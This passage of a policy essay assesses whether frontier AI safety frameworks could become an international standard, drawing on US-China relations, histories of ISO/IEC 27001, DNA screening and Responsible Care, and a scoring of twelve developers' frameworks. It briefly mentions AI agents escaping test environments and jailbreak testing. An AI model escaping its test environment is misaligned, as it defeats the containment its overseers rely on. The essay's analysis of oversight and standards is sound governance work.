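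TC260 and the American agencies describe similar incidents with agents, so loss of control looks like common ground, but it has lower priority in China than the wording suggests. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, one major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term.

Security rivalry limits what experts can share. *Red Lines* treats China's advanced AI as a serious and growing threat to American national security, partly because developers release the systems with open weights. TC260 lists export controls imposed by "individual countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain, which an American delegate could not accept in an international standard. Committees can leave such statements out, but the secrecy of the best biological test tasks is harder to avoid, because a laboratory has good reason not to explain them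 to a rival government.

China is also outside the ten-member network of government institutes, so it has no part in writing the network's best practice. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes CnAISDA as pivotal for frontier AI governance in China, though it faces substantial domestic challenges. If SC 42 based a test standard on the network's guidance, Chinese experts would have their first chance to change it in committee. It would be wiser to invite comments from CnAISDA's members before then.

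The US and Chinese governments both want to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described work on a protocol with China for this purpose, in remarks reposted by Clawdbytes (2026). In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to SCSP, but neither agreed to slow development. They must also decide which officials should do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and that China has a similar problem.

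Technical experts have a better starting point than diplomats. Tse and colleagues cite an ISO/IEC standard on risk assessment, the EU Code and NIST, and thank Western researchers for comments. Their risk management stages, from identifying risks to treating them, largely follow the order in ISO 31000. The table gives rough estimates of how different clauses would fare in a committee that included China and the United States.

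| Clause | Prospect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms, named responsible staff and written risk assessments | Good | Both sides already use similar risk-management steps |
| Testing for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks before release | Good as a duty, poor for the details | Both fear misuse, but the best test tasks are secret |
| Testing the most capable form that users could create | Fair | The wording is neutral, but open-weight developers would bear more of the cost |
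| Recording agents' escapes from test environments | Fair | Both have described such cases, but companies may resist sharing them abroad |
| Evidence required at each stage of release | Fair | Z.AI has released a model in stages, but other developers may want to publish at once |
| One numerical limit for releasing any model | Poor | It could stop open releases while similar closed models stayed on sale |
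| User monitoring and the power to withdraw a model | Very poor as a universal rule | Open-weight developers cannot comply after release |
| Access for foreign government evaluators | Very poor | Each side would suspect the other of spying |
| Controls on politically harmful content | Very poor | Governments disagree about what counts as harm |

The clauses in the first half of the table could fit into one international standard, with separate requirements for closed and open models where necessary. Each country could then enforce it in its own way. TC260 could adopt the text as a national standard and the CAC could use it in spot checks, while American developers would have to address it in the frameworks they publish under California law. Each government could still set a numerical limit later, and the limits would be easier to compare if developers in both countries had measured the same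 thing.

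## Three earlier industry codes: information security, DNA synthesis and chemicals

Companies in other industries have tried to turn their own safety practices into common rules. In the early 1990s, a few large British companies helped write an information security code that became ISO/IEC 27001, which organisations around the world now use. DNA manufacturers agreed in 2009 on a way to screen orders, and in 2024 ISO published a standard that covers such screening. Chemical companies kept their programme, Responsible Care, inside their trade associations and required outside certification only after 17 years.

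### From a British code to ISO/IEC 27001

BSI's *Information Security* (2002) names seven companies that developed the British information-security code together: BOC, BT, Marks and Spencer, Midland Bank, Nationwide Building Society, Shell and Unilever. Many accounts instead trace the standard to an internal manual that Shell gave to the project. Most of these companies bought computer systems rather than making them, so they were writing advice to protect themselves. Frontier AI developers would be writing rules about harm to other people, which gives them less reason to be strict.

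According to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*, the working party began in 1992, and the British government took part through its Department of Trade and Industry. The government was slower to act as a customer. In December 1993 an MP asked whether the Home Office had put the new code into its contracts with computer suppliers, and the minister instead cited the government's own security rules (Hansard, 1993).

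| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By December 1993 | BSI publishes the code of practice |
| February 1995 | The code becomes a British Standard, BS 7799 |
| April 1997 | A scheme called c:cure gives companies a framework for applying it |
| February 1998 | BSI adds Part 2, a specification that auditors can check |
| 2000 | ISO and IEC adopt the code as ISO/IEC 17799 |
| 2005 | Part 2 becomes ISO/IEC 27001 |

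The most important step was Part 2, which SANS Institute (2004) dates to February 1998. The original code recommended security measures, more than 100 in the later ISO edition, but did not require them. A company could ask an outsider to inspect its work, but it could not obtain formal certification because there was no official scheme. Part 2 contained requirements, so a company could now fail an inspection.

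BSI took about five years to turn advice into an auditable standard, and ISO and IEC took another seven to adopt it. The specific measures became somewhat less binding in the process. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation assesses its own risks, decides which it will accept, and chooses its security measures accordingly. It must compare its choice with a standard list and explain anything it leaves out. The auditor checks that the organisation did all this and that the chosen measures are in place, but the organisation decides how much security is enough.

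### Why certification spread, and what it shows

That freedom helped the standard spread, because a hospital, a bank and a ten-person software company could all use the same text. Customers also pressed their suppliers to adopt it. In *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards*, BSI promotes certification as a way to gain the trust of trading partners and governments. Certification also saves work. If 50 customers each check the same 30 suppliers, they carry out 1,500 reviews, but 30 audits are enough if every customer accepts each supplier's certificate.

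Private certification bodies check compliance, normally with a visit every year and a full audit every three years. National accreditation services supervise these bodies, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The company also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. A firm with 40 offices could certify one data centre and still advertise the certificate, and a careless customer might assume it covered the whole firm.

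It is hard to tell whether certified companies are more secure. The best-known studies of ISO/IEC 27001 measure business results rather than how many attacks companies prevented. Carol Hsu and colleagues found no significant effect on company performance in 2016, while Matteo Podrecca and colleagues found in 2022 that certified American companies became more profitable. Counting breaches would not settle the question either, because certified companies may be better at noticing breaches, and careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

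Individual cases at least show that a certified company can still be breached. MarketWatch reported in December 2017 that a unit of the accounting firm EY had certified information security at Equifax, an American credit bureau, before attackers stole data on about 147 million people. EY also audited the company's accounts.

A certificate that is too easy to get can attract untrustworthy companies. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard studied TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, and found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Disreputable sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. ISO/IEC 27001 audits are much more thorough than TRUSTe's checks. But OpenAI's certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, which works in the same way as ISO/IEC 27001, is evidence of organised management and not of a safe model.

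### Five DNA companies and their screening protocol

Of the three industries, DNA synthesis has risks most like those of frontier AI. Companies make DNA to order, and a malicious customer could order part of a dangerous virus, so a responsible company checks both the sequence and the buyer. As with AI, most customers are harmless, and a single mistake could affect people who never dealt with the company.

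Since researchers built a poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, American screening of synthetic DNA has developed through a series of reactive steps by companies and government, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). By 2009 two codes were competing, one of them written by the IASB, a small group led from Germany. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer who helped draft the IASB code, told *Scientific American* that the group would invite the whole industry to join, and that if enough companies did, the "standards wars" would be over (*Gene-makers put forward security standards*).

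Five larger companies launched their own group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), that November. They had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Their protocol requires members to compare the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with international reference data. Members also check customers, keep records, refuse and report suspicious orders, and follow relevant laws.

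Five companies could agree quickly, but their 80% market share overstates how protective the protocol was. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 50 companies made gene-length DNA at roughly that time, so the founders were about a tenth of the companies, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check. Market share is a better measure of how many ordinary orders companies screen than of how hard it is to avoid screening. Similarly, the six companies that signed the White House accord probably serve most users of frontier AI, but they cannot stop an attacker from using another developer's model.

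The consortium did little checking after admission. Companies had to show that they could screen orders before joining, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that members faced no required retest. The American government's guidance was voluntary, both in the draft published in the Federal Register (2009), in the same month as the IGSC protocol, and in the final version in 2010. Fifteen years later, Sophie Peresson of IBBIS, an international organisation that works on DNA screening, still described screening as voluntary and inconsistent, and pointed out in *Taking stock of the biosecurity landscape* (2025) that this puts responsible companies at a disadvantage because screening costs money.

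### What ISO fixed and what it left to the provider

In March 2024, ISO published ISO 20688-2, a standard on the production and quality control of synthetic DNA that covers biosecurity among many other subjects (ISO 2024). It requires producers to have a documented process for assessing biosafety and biosecurity risk ("shall"). But the clause on managing those risks only recommends ("should") that they screen sequences against a list of pathogens and toxins and have a procedure for checking that customers are legitimate. A separate clause deals with the screening mechanism. Peresson describes the standard's treatment of screening as an overview with few details.

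| Question | IGSC protocol, 2009 | ISO 20688-2, clause on biorisk, 2024 | US federal policy, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company screen? | Yes, every gene order | Recommended | Yes, every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Against what? | The consortium's database and international reference data | "A list of pathogens and toxins" | A list and method that NIST maintains |
| Must it check customers? | Yes | Recommended | Yes |
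| Who tests the screening? | The consortium, before a company joins | The clause names nobody | NIST, which will also send test orders |

ISO made one definition stricter by setting the minimum length of a "sequence of concern" at 50 base pairs, whereas the 2009 draft guidance covered orders of at least 200. A shorter minimum makes it harder to avoid screening by ordering small pieces. Otherwise, a producer following the biorisk clause has to choose its own list, software and rule for when a match is suspicious.

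Elsewhere in the standard, ISO gives a formula for the accuracy of DNA sequencing, Q = −10 log₁₀(p), where p is the estimated probability that the machine has misread a letter. A score of 20 means one error in 100, and 30 means one in 1,000. The standard's definitions contain no comparable score for how often a company's screening misses a dangerous sequence. Customers have always cared about errors in the DNA they buy, so the industry already had a measure for them, but few customers would pay for better screening of other people's orders.

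Accuracy is also difficult to define. An IGSC working group built a prototype set of test sequences more than a decade after the protocol. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that biological risks vary widely and definitions of risk are ambiguous. Two companies can therefore disagree about whether screening should have flagged a sequence. Frontier developers have the same problem with jailbreaks, as the disputes over severity scores suggest.

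A further part of the ISO standard, ISO 20688-3, may add some detail. ISO (2026) registered it as a preliminary project in June, covering customer checks, orders split between suppliers, and benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory. But its scope describes "implementation guidance" and rules out binding lists and specific tools.

The American government has moved faster since then. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone spending federal life-sciences money to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. A certified benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not approved. This is the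 industry's closest parallel to a safeguard on an open-weight AI model, since both operate outside the supplier's control. However, a lock in a machine is probably harder to remove than a refusal trained into a model.

Outside testing with penalties therefore came 17 years after the companies' first common protocol, and the policy still does not cover privately funded buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to all suppliers, and major DNA companies support such legislation. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says this support is one reason the issue has political momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture.

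The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants attackers to remain unsure which providers might let an order through. Ordinary certification conflicts with this last aim because it usually publishes the names of those that pass, which helps attackers identify those that have not. The conflict is less serious for AI, because an attacker can try several models.

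### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide leaked toxic gas in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people. Chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. Canada's chemical industry association started the Responsible Care programme the following year, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

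American members had to take part as a condition of membership. The association wrote six codes, on subjects such as preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and running plants safely. Like most of today's AI frameworks, the codes dealt with management practices. They did not set limits on pollution. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association was reluctant to punish them, and by the late 1990s it had expelled nobody for poor performance.

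Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. They could do so because since 1987 US law had required members' and non-members' factories to report releases of listed toxic chemicals. They used these reports for American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 and weighted the chemicals by toxicity.

Large factories pollute more than small ones, so King and Lenox estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally release each year, and compared its actual releases with that figure. For example, a factory that releases 120 units when the normal figure is 100 is 20% dirtier than its peers. If it releases 100 units the next year and the normal figure falls to 90, it is only 11% dirtier, so it has improved faster than its peers. The researchers combined these results for each company and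 asked whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies.

Members of the chemical industry's programme did not improve their environmental performance faster than non-members, and some estimates showed them improving more slowly. Members also tended to pollute more than their peers to begin with, perhaps because polluters had more to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

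The association could still point to falling pollution, because the whole industry was getting cleaner. If members cut their releases by 50% over a decade and other companies cut theirs by 55%, a report that covers only members would make the code look successful. AI developers will be able to make similar claims. Refusal rates will probably rise at companies that follow a standard, but they may rise just as fast elsewhere.

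Later researchers found a more mixed record. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that Responsible Care raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study, they estimated that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. These estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. Still, a plausible explanation for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's equipment and injures its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. Companies may therefore follow a voluntary code most closely where they would otherwise pay for the damage themselves.

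Members also gained some protection from the effects of each other's accidents. Michael Barnett and King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the industry created Responsible Care. A shared code can therefore protect an industry's reputation even if it does little for the public. Frontier developers have the same motive, since a disaster at one company would damage trust in all of them.

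### After the industry added outside auditors

The American association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring independent certification in 2005. Members could choose to be audited against the council's own management system or a version that combined it with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Auditors now verified what members had previously reported about themselves, but they mainly checked how companies were managed, not whether pollution had fallen.

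The effect of certification on Responsible Care is hard to isolate, because the council introduced security rules and public reporting of members' results at around the same time. Evidence on ISO 14001 gives some reason for optimism. After adjusting for earlier pollution and compliance, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American factories reduced their pollution faster than uncertified ones. They called ISO 14001 a covenant with a "weak sword" because it relied on outside audits without requiring companies to publish the findings or imposing serious penalties. ISO 14001 also sets no pollution limits, so a process standard can apparently improve results if someone independent checks compliance.

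The threat of expulsion can also affect who joins. In 2003, Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes, including Responsible Care. More polluting companies tended to join programmes without clear penalties, but this was not true of a forestry programme whose association had expelled members. A group such as the Frontier Model Forum could also threaten expulsion, though expelling a member would be difficult because only a few members fund it.

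### How frontier AI differs

The table compares the three industries with frontier AI.

| | Information security | DNA synthesis | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Almost any organisation | About 50 makers of gene-length DNA around 2010 | Fewer than 200 American members at first | At least 12 with published frameworks |
| Pace of change | Fast, but basic measures last for years | Moderate, and rising with benchtop machines | Slow, since plants run for decades | New models within weeks |
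| Agreed measure of results | None for overall security | None for screening accuracy until NIST sets one | Toxic releases, reported by law | Several competing tests |
| Main outside pressure | Customers | Federal funding rules, from 2026 | Public anger and the threat of regulation | New laws, lawsuits and the White House |
| From shared text to auditable rules or outside checks | About 5 years | 17 years | 17 years | Under 3 years, if companies hire auditors on time |

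The last figure for AI covers the period from the Seoul commitments in May 2024 to the end of 2026, by which time six companies have promised the White House they will have auditors. This figure makes the industry look better than it should, because those auditors will have no common standard to apply.

Agreement is easier among a small number of companies, as the five DNA companies found, but the results are harder to study. If six developers followed a standard and six did not, the usual formula for sample size implies that researchers could reliably detect only a very large difference between the groups, of about 1.6 standard deviations or more. King and Lenox had hundreds of companies to compare. For frontier AI, auditors and independent testers will have to examine each company individually.

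The lack of an agreed measure is a bigger problem. Without compulsory reports of toxic releases, the public might still believe that Responsible Care had cleaned up the industry. Companies outside the programme had to file those reports too, so members could be compared with non-members. A frontier standard that only its supporters follow cannot produce that comparison, so legislators would need to require a few common figures from every developer, such as incidents and results on a standard jailbreak test. The history of information security suggests that organisations can otherwise collect certificates for decades without anyone being able to show how much safer they have become.

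Customer pressure, which made ISO/IEC 27001 succeed, is likely to be weaker for frontier safety standards. A bank wants its software supplier to protect the bank's data, but it has much less reason to care whether the supplier's model could help a stranger make a weapon. AI developers' customers will probably demand standards for privacy and reliability first.

### RAND's four models and the historical record

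*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) draws on case studies of other industries and 17 interviews to develop four governance models for AI. It focuses mainly on protecting AI models from theft and misuse, rather than on deciding which capabilities are too dangerous. Its ratings are judgements. The last column adds the nearest case from the three histories.

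| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High | The proposed law on DNA screening |
| Government buys only from approved developers | Medium | Medium | Medium | The 2026 DNA policy |
| Industry group certifies members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | Responsible Care after 2005 |
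| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Responsible Care before 2005; DNA screening from 2009 |

The histories mostly support this order. Self-regulation produced the texts quickly but could not constrain companies that stayed out or members that did little. The rating for industry certification looks too pessimistic in one respect, because ISO/IEC 27001 shows that many companies will seek a voluntary certificate when customers ask for it. But that standard let companies decide how much security they needed.

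RAND's other cases show why independent checks matter. The US Defense Department used to let contractors declare their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. A 2019 audit of a sample of contractors found that they had applied the rules inconsistently and that some lacked basic protections such as a second login step. The department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Auditors also need testing. Mitch and colleagues report that some approved scanning tools in the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so merchants with serious flaws received certificates.

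The payment card industry wrote and enforced its own security rules without a law, but it is an imperfect model for AI companies, attractive as it is. Fraud at a careless merchant cost the banks and card companies money, and they could stop a merchant from taking cards. RAND distinguishes such cases from industries like nuclear power, where a failure mainly harms outsiders and companies have too little reason to prevent it. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, and no AI developer can cut off a competitor.

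Government rules have failed in other ways. Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants for more than a decade, and their authority to enforce the programme expired in 2023. The health department has to police more than a million organisations that handle medical records, and at one point had only 60 investigators. A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, so it could look at each one closely if it could hire people who understood the models.

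The electricity industry combined the two approaches. After a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the United States, power companies created a council, now called NERC, to write voluntary reliability rules. Some companies did not fully follow them, and NERC asked for legal powers. Congress granted these in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. Industry experts still draft the standards, but a federal commission approves them, and companies that break them face penalties.

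Mitch and colleagues describe this arrangement but do not develop it as a separate model for AI. It deserves more attention because it would use developers' knowledge without giving them the final decision. It does not guarantee strict rules, however. A 2019 review found that NERC's cybersecurity standards still left out some recognised good practice. The arrangement also took 40 years and two major blackouts to create. Frontier developers already have a draft of their rules, and several governments are asking for more.

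## Twelve frameworks scored: would a standard raise practice or freeze it?

A committee that starts from developers' frameworks needs to know how much those frameworks commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and later revised, scored all twelve. Lily Stelling wrote it with five colleagues at SaferAI, which also employs the leader of SC 42's safety study. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passages from all twelve would score 54%.

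### How the researchers scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI. The scores therefore measure how close each framework comes to SaferAI's own idea of good practice, which the researchers call aspirational.

The criteria fall into four parts, each worth a quarter of the total. Within each part, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for addressing it partially, 50% for moderately, and up to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency.

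| Part | Lowest | Median | Best single developer | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 5% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Whole framework | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

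The last column uses the highest score on each separate criterion, so it is well above what any one company achieved.

Developers have the most to learn from each other in governance. G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, and OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% for board oversight, but the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Risk analysis is weak everywhere. No framework sets a measurable limit for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and none sets the probability at which the company would consider a severe harm unacceptable. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for new kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

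Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist but few companies adopt them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a committee could write firm governance clauses now, but it would probably have to revise any clause on acceptable risk later.

### Three levels a committee could choose

A committee could require only what all twelve frameworks already contain. That shared content would score at most 6%, the average of the lowest scores in the four parts, and possibly less, because frameworks that do badly in the same part can leave out different things. The developers could then all advertise that they met an international standard without changing anything.

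A standard set at the median score for each part would require more. Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 already reach all four medians. The other nine, including Google DeepMind (12% on governance) and xAI (5% on treating risks), would have to improve on at least one part. If they did only what the standard required, the average total score would rise from 19% to 23%.

If the committee required the best practice found on every criterion, all twelve frameworks would have to improve, Anthropic's by 20 points and Cohere's by 46. The five companies that led in capabilities may find some of these practices hard to copy. Other companies earned 16 of the 65 top scores, and a company without dangerous models can promise a strict audit more easily. Even this standard would have gaps. For example, all twelve frameworks scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

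The best level to require probably differs between the parts. A standard that required the best practice in governance and the median elsewhere would score 32%, close to Anthropic's total. Most of the new duties would be familiar to banks.

### Scoring promises instead of conduct

One objection to scoring frameworks is that a company may do more or less than its framework says. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally contains them. Its draft framework also had numerical thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published a month after the model, omitted the thresholds.

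Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a process was present but not how good it was. The ranking depends on the method too. They scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it also considered research and other conduct. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but a committee should still have someone else check those scores.

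Disagreements over single criteria matter less. If all 65 had equal weight, moving one score from 25% to 50% would change the total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, but lifting Cohere to the median would take about 25.

The focus on documents is less of a problem for a standards committee than for a customer choosing the safest model. An auditor can only hold a company to what it has written, and California can fine large developers that break their own frameworks. A company that scores 18% may still be safe, but outsiders have little to enforce.

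The scores also go out of date. Anthropic earned 100% on the timing of evaluations because its 2025 policy required them after a fixed period or a set increase in effective compute. Its current policy instead requires a risk report every three to six months. A committee that adopted the top-scoring rule on timing would have adopted one that Anthropic had already replaced.

### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

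Anthropic has the oldest framework and publishes reasons for most changes, so its history is a good test of what a standard might have prevented. The table shows some of the main changes from its changelog. The last column assumes a standard already contained the old rule. "Blocked" means Anthropic would have had to either persuade a committee to change the rule or stop claiming to conform.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Effect of a standard |
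|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments every six months instead of three | Teams were putting frequent tests ahead of thorough ones | Blocked, probably for ill |
| October 2024 | An overall case that a model is well below a threshold replaces tests chosen in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks and change too often | Blocked, with mixed results: the new rule is more flexible but harder to audit |
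| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself leads to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | The original level of ability did not justify them | Blocked, probably at some expense |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels | Blocked, probably for good |
| May 2025 | Required security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they add little risk | Blocked at least for a time, for good |
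| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | A careful developer that paused alone could leave less careful ones ahead | Blocked, with results that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | An oversight trust outside the board can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given | Allowed, since it adds a protection |
| July 2026 | The automated-research threshold does not count AI's help if overall progress stays steady | The threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration | Blocked until others agreed |

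Anthropic's May 2025 security change may have been reasonable, but the company made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level of security. The 2026 change to its novel-weapons threshold came similarly late. When a company revises a rule just before having to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it learned something or ran out of time to comply.

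Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to pause, was the most controversial. The company now argues that if one developer pauses and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI noted that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

The employee who led the rewrite said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. A critic replied in the post's discussion on the forum LessWrong that the old text read as an unconditional policy and that Anthropic's staff had never described it as depending on other companies. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that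 many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic would not.

Anthropic used a right it had reserved, but a promise that a company can withdraw once keeping it becomes difficult gives other people little protection.

The rewrite also made useful additions. When an outside review takes place, the reviewer may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. This goes some way towards the promise on which every framework had scored zero. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of goals, though it does not treat them as firm commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though it judged the result itself.

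The July change caused difficulties within months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold that the company had revised a week before that date. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they make the policy hard to audit because some of its strictest duties apply only once a particular model crosses the threshold.

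On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It did not pause development. The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, so a researcher scoring only its policy would have expected less caution than it showed. But because no rule required the pause, Anthropic can decide alone when to end it.

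### Three years to write, five years to review

Anthropic's nine versions span 1,023 days, less time than ISO usually takes to produce one standard. The median gap between versions was about six weeks. Many of those updates were small, so the two large rewrites, which came 13 and 16 months after the previous major version, are a fairer comparison. At that rate, a developer would rewrite its framework about twice while a committee drafted a standard, and about four more times before ISO's five-year review.

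A committee that started with Anthropic's policy in September 2023 and took three years would have published its standard in September 2026. The standard might well have required the 6× safety buffer that Anthropic had dropped almost two years earlier. The committee might not have reviewed that requirement until 2031.

A good committee would have noticed the problem while drafting. It would also have rejected some changes that a single company can make quickly. A committee's delay matters more for some rules than for others. Anthropic's duty to protect people who report safety problems has needed little change since the company adopted it, but some of the company's test methods lasted about a year.

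### The case for a floor

Supporters of codification expect it to help most with the companies that do least. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei offers an alternative he calls the "Race to the Top". A company attracts good candidates by adopting a responsible practice, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. This may explain why the number of frameworks grew from one to twelve, but it has not spread their contents nearly as well. The median framework still scored only a third of what the best practices combined would earn.

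A standard would also make promises harder to withdraw. Between two versions of its framework in 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous acceleration of AI research had included the example of doubling the rates of 2020 to 2024. The company replaced that example with a reference to "historical rates" and removed the names of the three internal councils that might review its decisions. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Under a standard, each company would have had to justify its changes to outsiders or stop claiming to conform.

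The strongest reason for a common floor comes from Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their overall protection and delay its own models until it can. It would struggle to get such evidence today. A shared standard with outside audits could provide it, which would bring the promise into effect.

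The word "all" is the difficulty, because a developer can ignore a voluntary standard, and one that does could be enough to release Anthropic from its promise. Six companies that promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral, had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring.

### How a floor becomes a ceiling

Critics worry that once a company has a certificate, its managers will see no reason to do more. If every developer below the median in a part rose to it and nobody else changed, the average total score would increase by almost four points. But if the developers above the median also fell back to it, the average would drop from 19.1% to 18.5%. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose about 15 points each, and a weaker framework matters more at a company whose models can do more harm.

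Incumbents may also write a standard that requires only what they already do. Suppose the twelve developers were the only voters, and each supported only a total score that it already reached. A two-thirds majority needs eight votes, so the highest standard they could pass would be 16%, the score of the eighth-ranked company. Users, academics and officials would push for more, but the developers would know much more about what complying with each clause would involve.

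A standard can also lock in early methods. Anthropic's three-month interval is a small example, since it was meant to increase safety but led to rushed tests. The company could have hired more testers, but a standard would have kept the interval in place while people argued about it. For years after NIST advised against routine password changes, payment card rules still required merchants to make them every 90 days.

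Leaders sometimes stay above the minimum. OpenAI, for example, kept its more ambitious Preparedness Framework after writing a separate one to comply with the law. A company may also exceed a standard to recruit researchers, please customers or protect itself in court. Results in older industries are mixed. Factories certified under ISO 14001 improved faster than others, but members of Responsible Care did not.

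A minimum standard seems worth having for governance, reporting and outside access, where leading companies are unlikely to abandon good practices just because a weaker rule exists. The risk of freezing practice is greater for tests and pass marks, because a company has a direct reason to stop improving a test it already passes.

### Keeping a standard up to date

**Process standards** age slowly because they leave the details to the developer. They can still deal with rules that change at convenient moments. An invented clause might read:

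> For twelve months after changing a capability threshold or required safeguard, the developer shall assess each new model under both the old and the new rule and publish both results.

This clause would have covered the security change of May 2025, the novel-weapons change of May 2026 and the research threshold of July 2026. It would not have prevented any of them, so Anthropic could still have adopted a better rule immediately. But readers would have seen whether the new wording changed the outcome. The clause contains no test or number that could become obsolete. Its weakness is that a developer could publish an embarrassing result and still release the model.

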